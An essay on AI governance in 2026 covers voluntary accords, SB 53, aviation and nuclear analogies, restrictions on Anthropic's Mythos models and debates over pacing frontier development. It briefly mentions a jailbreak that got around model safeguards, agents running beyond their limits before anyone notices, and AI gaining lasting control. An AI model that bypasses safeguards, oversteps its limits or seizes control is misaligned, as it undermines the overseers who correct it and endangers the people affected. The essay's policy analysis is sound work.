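
### Voluntary promises

In late September 2026, the leaders of the largest American AI companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". It commits them to "robust internal controls", but CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes the accord as voluntary.

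The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The call has no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

Companies' own safety rules can have real effects, as the delays to GPT-6 Astra showed. But OpenAI itself assigned the "critical" rating that led to those delays, under rules it had written and could change. Laws such as SB 53 make some of these rules binding, but only while the company keeps them in its safety plan.

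### What evidence there is that rules work

Nobody has measured the effect of AI laws on catastrophic risk, and doing so would be very hard. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1% without a rule and 0.5% with it. The chance of ten safe years is then 90% without the rule and 95% with it, so a safe decade would be very weak evidence that the rule worked. The Delphi panel gave lower risk estimates with mitigations, but these show only what the experts expect.

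There is no good comparison group either, because the same few companies sell the same models almost everywhere. SB 53 and the EU's duties were already in force when the break-ins of 2026 happened and evidently didn't prevent them, but nobody knows how many others they prevented.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats SB 53 partly as a way to produce the missing evidence. Companies have most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions and makes them disclose the results, which the government can check. From January 2027, California must publish a yearly summary of critical incidents. The definition of a critical incident is so narrow that the first summary could be nearly empty, but that wouldn't be proof of safety.

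Researchers would learn more by measuring outcomes that happen often, such as how many hours agents spend beyond their limits before anyone notices, or how often outside testers find a danger that the developer missed. If those figures improved after a law took effect, and improved most at the companies it covered, that would be decent evidence that the law worked, but it wouldn't show how much the chance of a catastrophe had fallen.

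### Lessons from aviation and nuclear power

Supporters of regulation often point to aviation. Worldwide, the chance of dying on a commercial flight fell from about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Rules contributed to this, but so did better engines, navigation and training. Certification can also fail. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, after regulators had left much of the safety assessment to Boeing staff.

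After those crashes, investigators found the cause, and governments grounded every aircraft of that type until Boeing had fixed it. AI regulators often can't do the same, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Closed models are easier to withdraw than aircraft are to ground, because they run on computers that the developer controls or can cut off.

Aviation also became safer by learning from accidents, each of which killed at most a few hundred people. This could work for ordinary AI failures, but not for extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from it. A new airliner also takes years to certify, whereas the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete was doubling in months.

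Nuclear power and weapons depend on materials that are hard to make and fairly easy to track. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Treaties and inspections probably helped, as did alliances and cost. The nearest equivalent for AI is the large supply of advanced chips needed to train a leading model. Controlling chips can slow the training of new models, but it does much less to stop a finished model from spreading. A thief can copy the model, leaving the original in place, and run it on far fewer chips than were needed to train it.

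### The access restrictions of 2026

With closed models, governments and companies could test the idea of withholding AI from use. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected partners, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. In June the American government went further and restricted foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

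*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the government lifted the restriction on 30 June. American researchers had tested the safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong", and Anthropic had to accept conditions such as reporting malicious activity.

The main argument for restricting access is that it gives defenders time to make repairs. If defenders fixed half of the remaining vulnerable computers each month, a three-week head start would leave about 62% of the originally vulnerable computers exposed, while three months would leave 12.5%.

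The April restriction gained less time against rival companies than against open-weight developers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed "The Last Ones" by the end of April, so on that test a rival company caught up in about three weeks. The open-weight Kimi K3 completed the test once in July, and AISI usually estimates that open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months.

That lag is probably the better measure, because a company can monitor a closed model and ban attackers, while anyone can run an open-weight one unsupervised. The restriction may still have given defenders several months, even though rivals caught up within weeks, as critics point out. Its benefit depends on how many flaws defenders repaired in that time that they would otherwise have left open, and there is no public count of these.

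Riegler and colleagues think restrictions on a single model are necessary but not enough. Anthropic said the June order was a response to a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

What an attacker can do also depends on the software around the model. Riegler and colleagues cite a comparison in which the same model solved from 20% to 80% of a set of tasks, depending on that software. They want whoever builds and controls the whole system to assess its dangers, a role that current law doesn't clearly cover.

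The June restriction also hurt defenders. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. If AI becomes essential for finding and repairing flaws, a sudden ban could leave them less safe, especially if attackers kept using other models.

### Who should set the pace

Amodei proposed a more systematic approach on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists five requirements for the leading companies:

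- risk assessments before they train advanced models or use them internally;
- independent safety tests, with government power to block unsafe models;
- outside evaluators with employee-like access;
- a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps to build its successor;
- safety thresholds that they must meet before making models more capable.

These would go well beyond SB 53, which doesn't let California block a model. The waiting period of 60 to 90 days is fairly modest. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, it is about half a doubling, and the actual delay would be shorter because people and older models could keep working during it. Anthropic itself plans to try a wait of only 14 days, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six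 weeks to improve security and alignment.

Some politicians think this is far too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Amodei replies that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. A ban would avoid the need to judge each model's safety, but it would require a workable definition of superintelligence and a way to enforce the ban abroad.

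David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, has since 2025 accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", in which companies shape rules to serve themselves. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him calling an earlier plan for compulsory testing a "DMV for AI", after the American vehicle-licensing offices known for their queues. He expects the tests to slow American companies down and let China win.

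The concern about regulatory capture is reasonable. If testing costs every company $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million but only 0.025% for one that earns $20 billion. Amodei also wants tighter limits on China's access to chips and on the copying of American models, which would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. But he would let states pass stricter laws and keep companies liable for harm even if they had followed the rules, and a company that only wanted protection would be unlikely to ask for either.

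Existing state laws exempt small companies from most duties, so they are not much of a barrier to start-ups. The claim that large companies will shape regulation to suit themselves is a better reason to have independent people write the tests than to have no tests.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) shares Sacks's distrust of Amodei but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, so doesn't want the industry to regulate itself. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace.

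Giving governments the power to block any AI model also has dangers. An agency with that power could favour the president's friends, and the June order showed how quickly one government could cut off users around the world. Published standards, appeals to a court and more than one licensed tester would reduce the risk of abuse while keeping the ability to withdraw a dangerous model. Zuckerberg's plan to spread powerful AI widely might give up that ability.

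Kapoor and colleagues would rely less on controlling models and more on resilience. If a hospital can keep working when its computers fail, it doesn't matter much whether the attacker used Claude, Kimi K3 or no AI. Resilience measures also avoid most of the arguments about regulatory capture and concentrated power, since nobody has to decide who may build which models.

They work best against damage that people can survive and repair. They would help much less against an AI that had already gained lasting control, or a pathogen that spread faster than anyone could make a vaccine. They also take years and cost money that organisations may not want to spend. A hospital that pays for a second blood-testing system may never need it, and its managers will have to justify the expense every year it goes unused.
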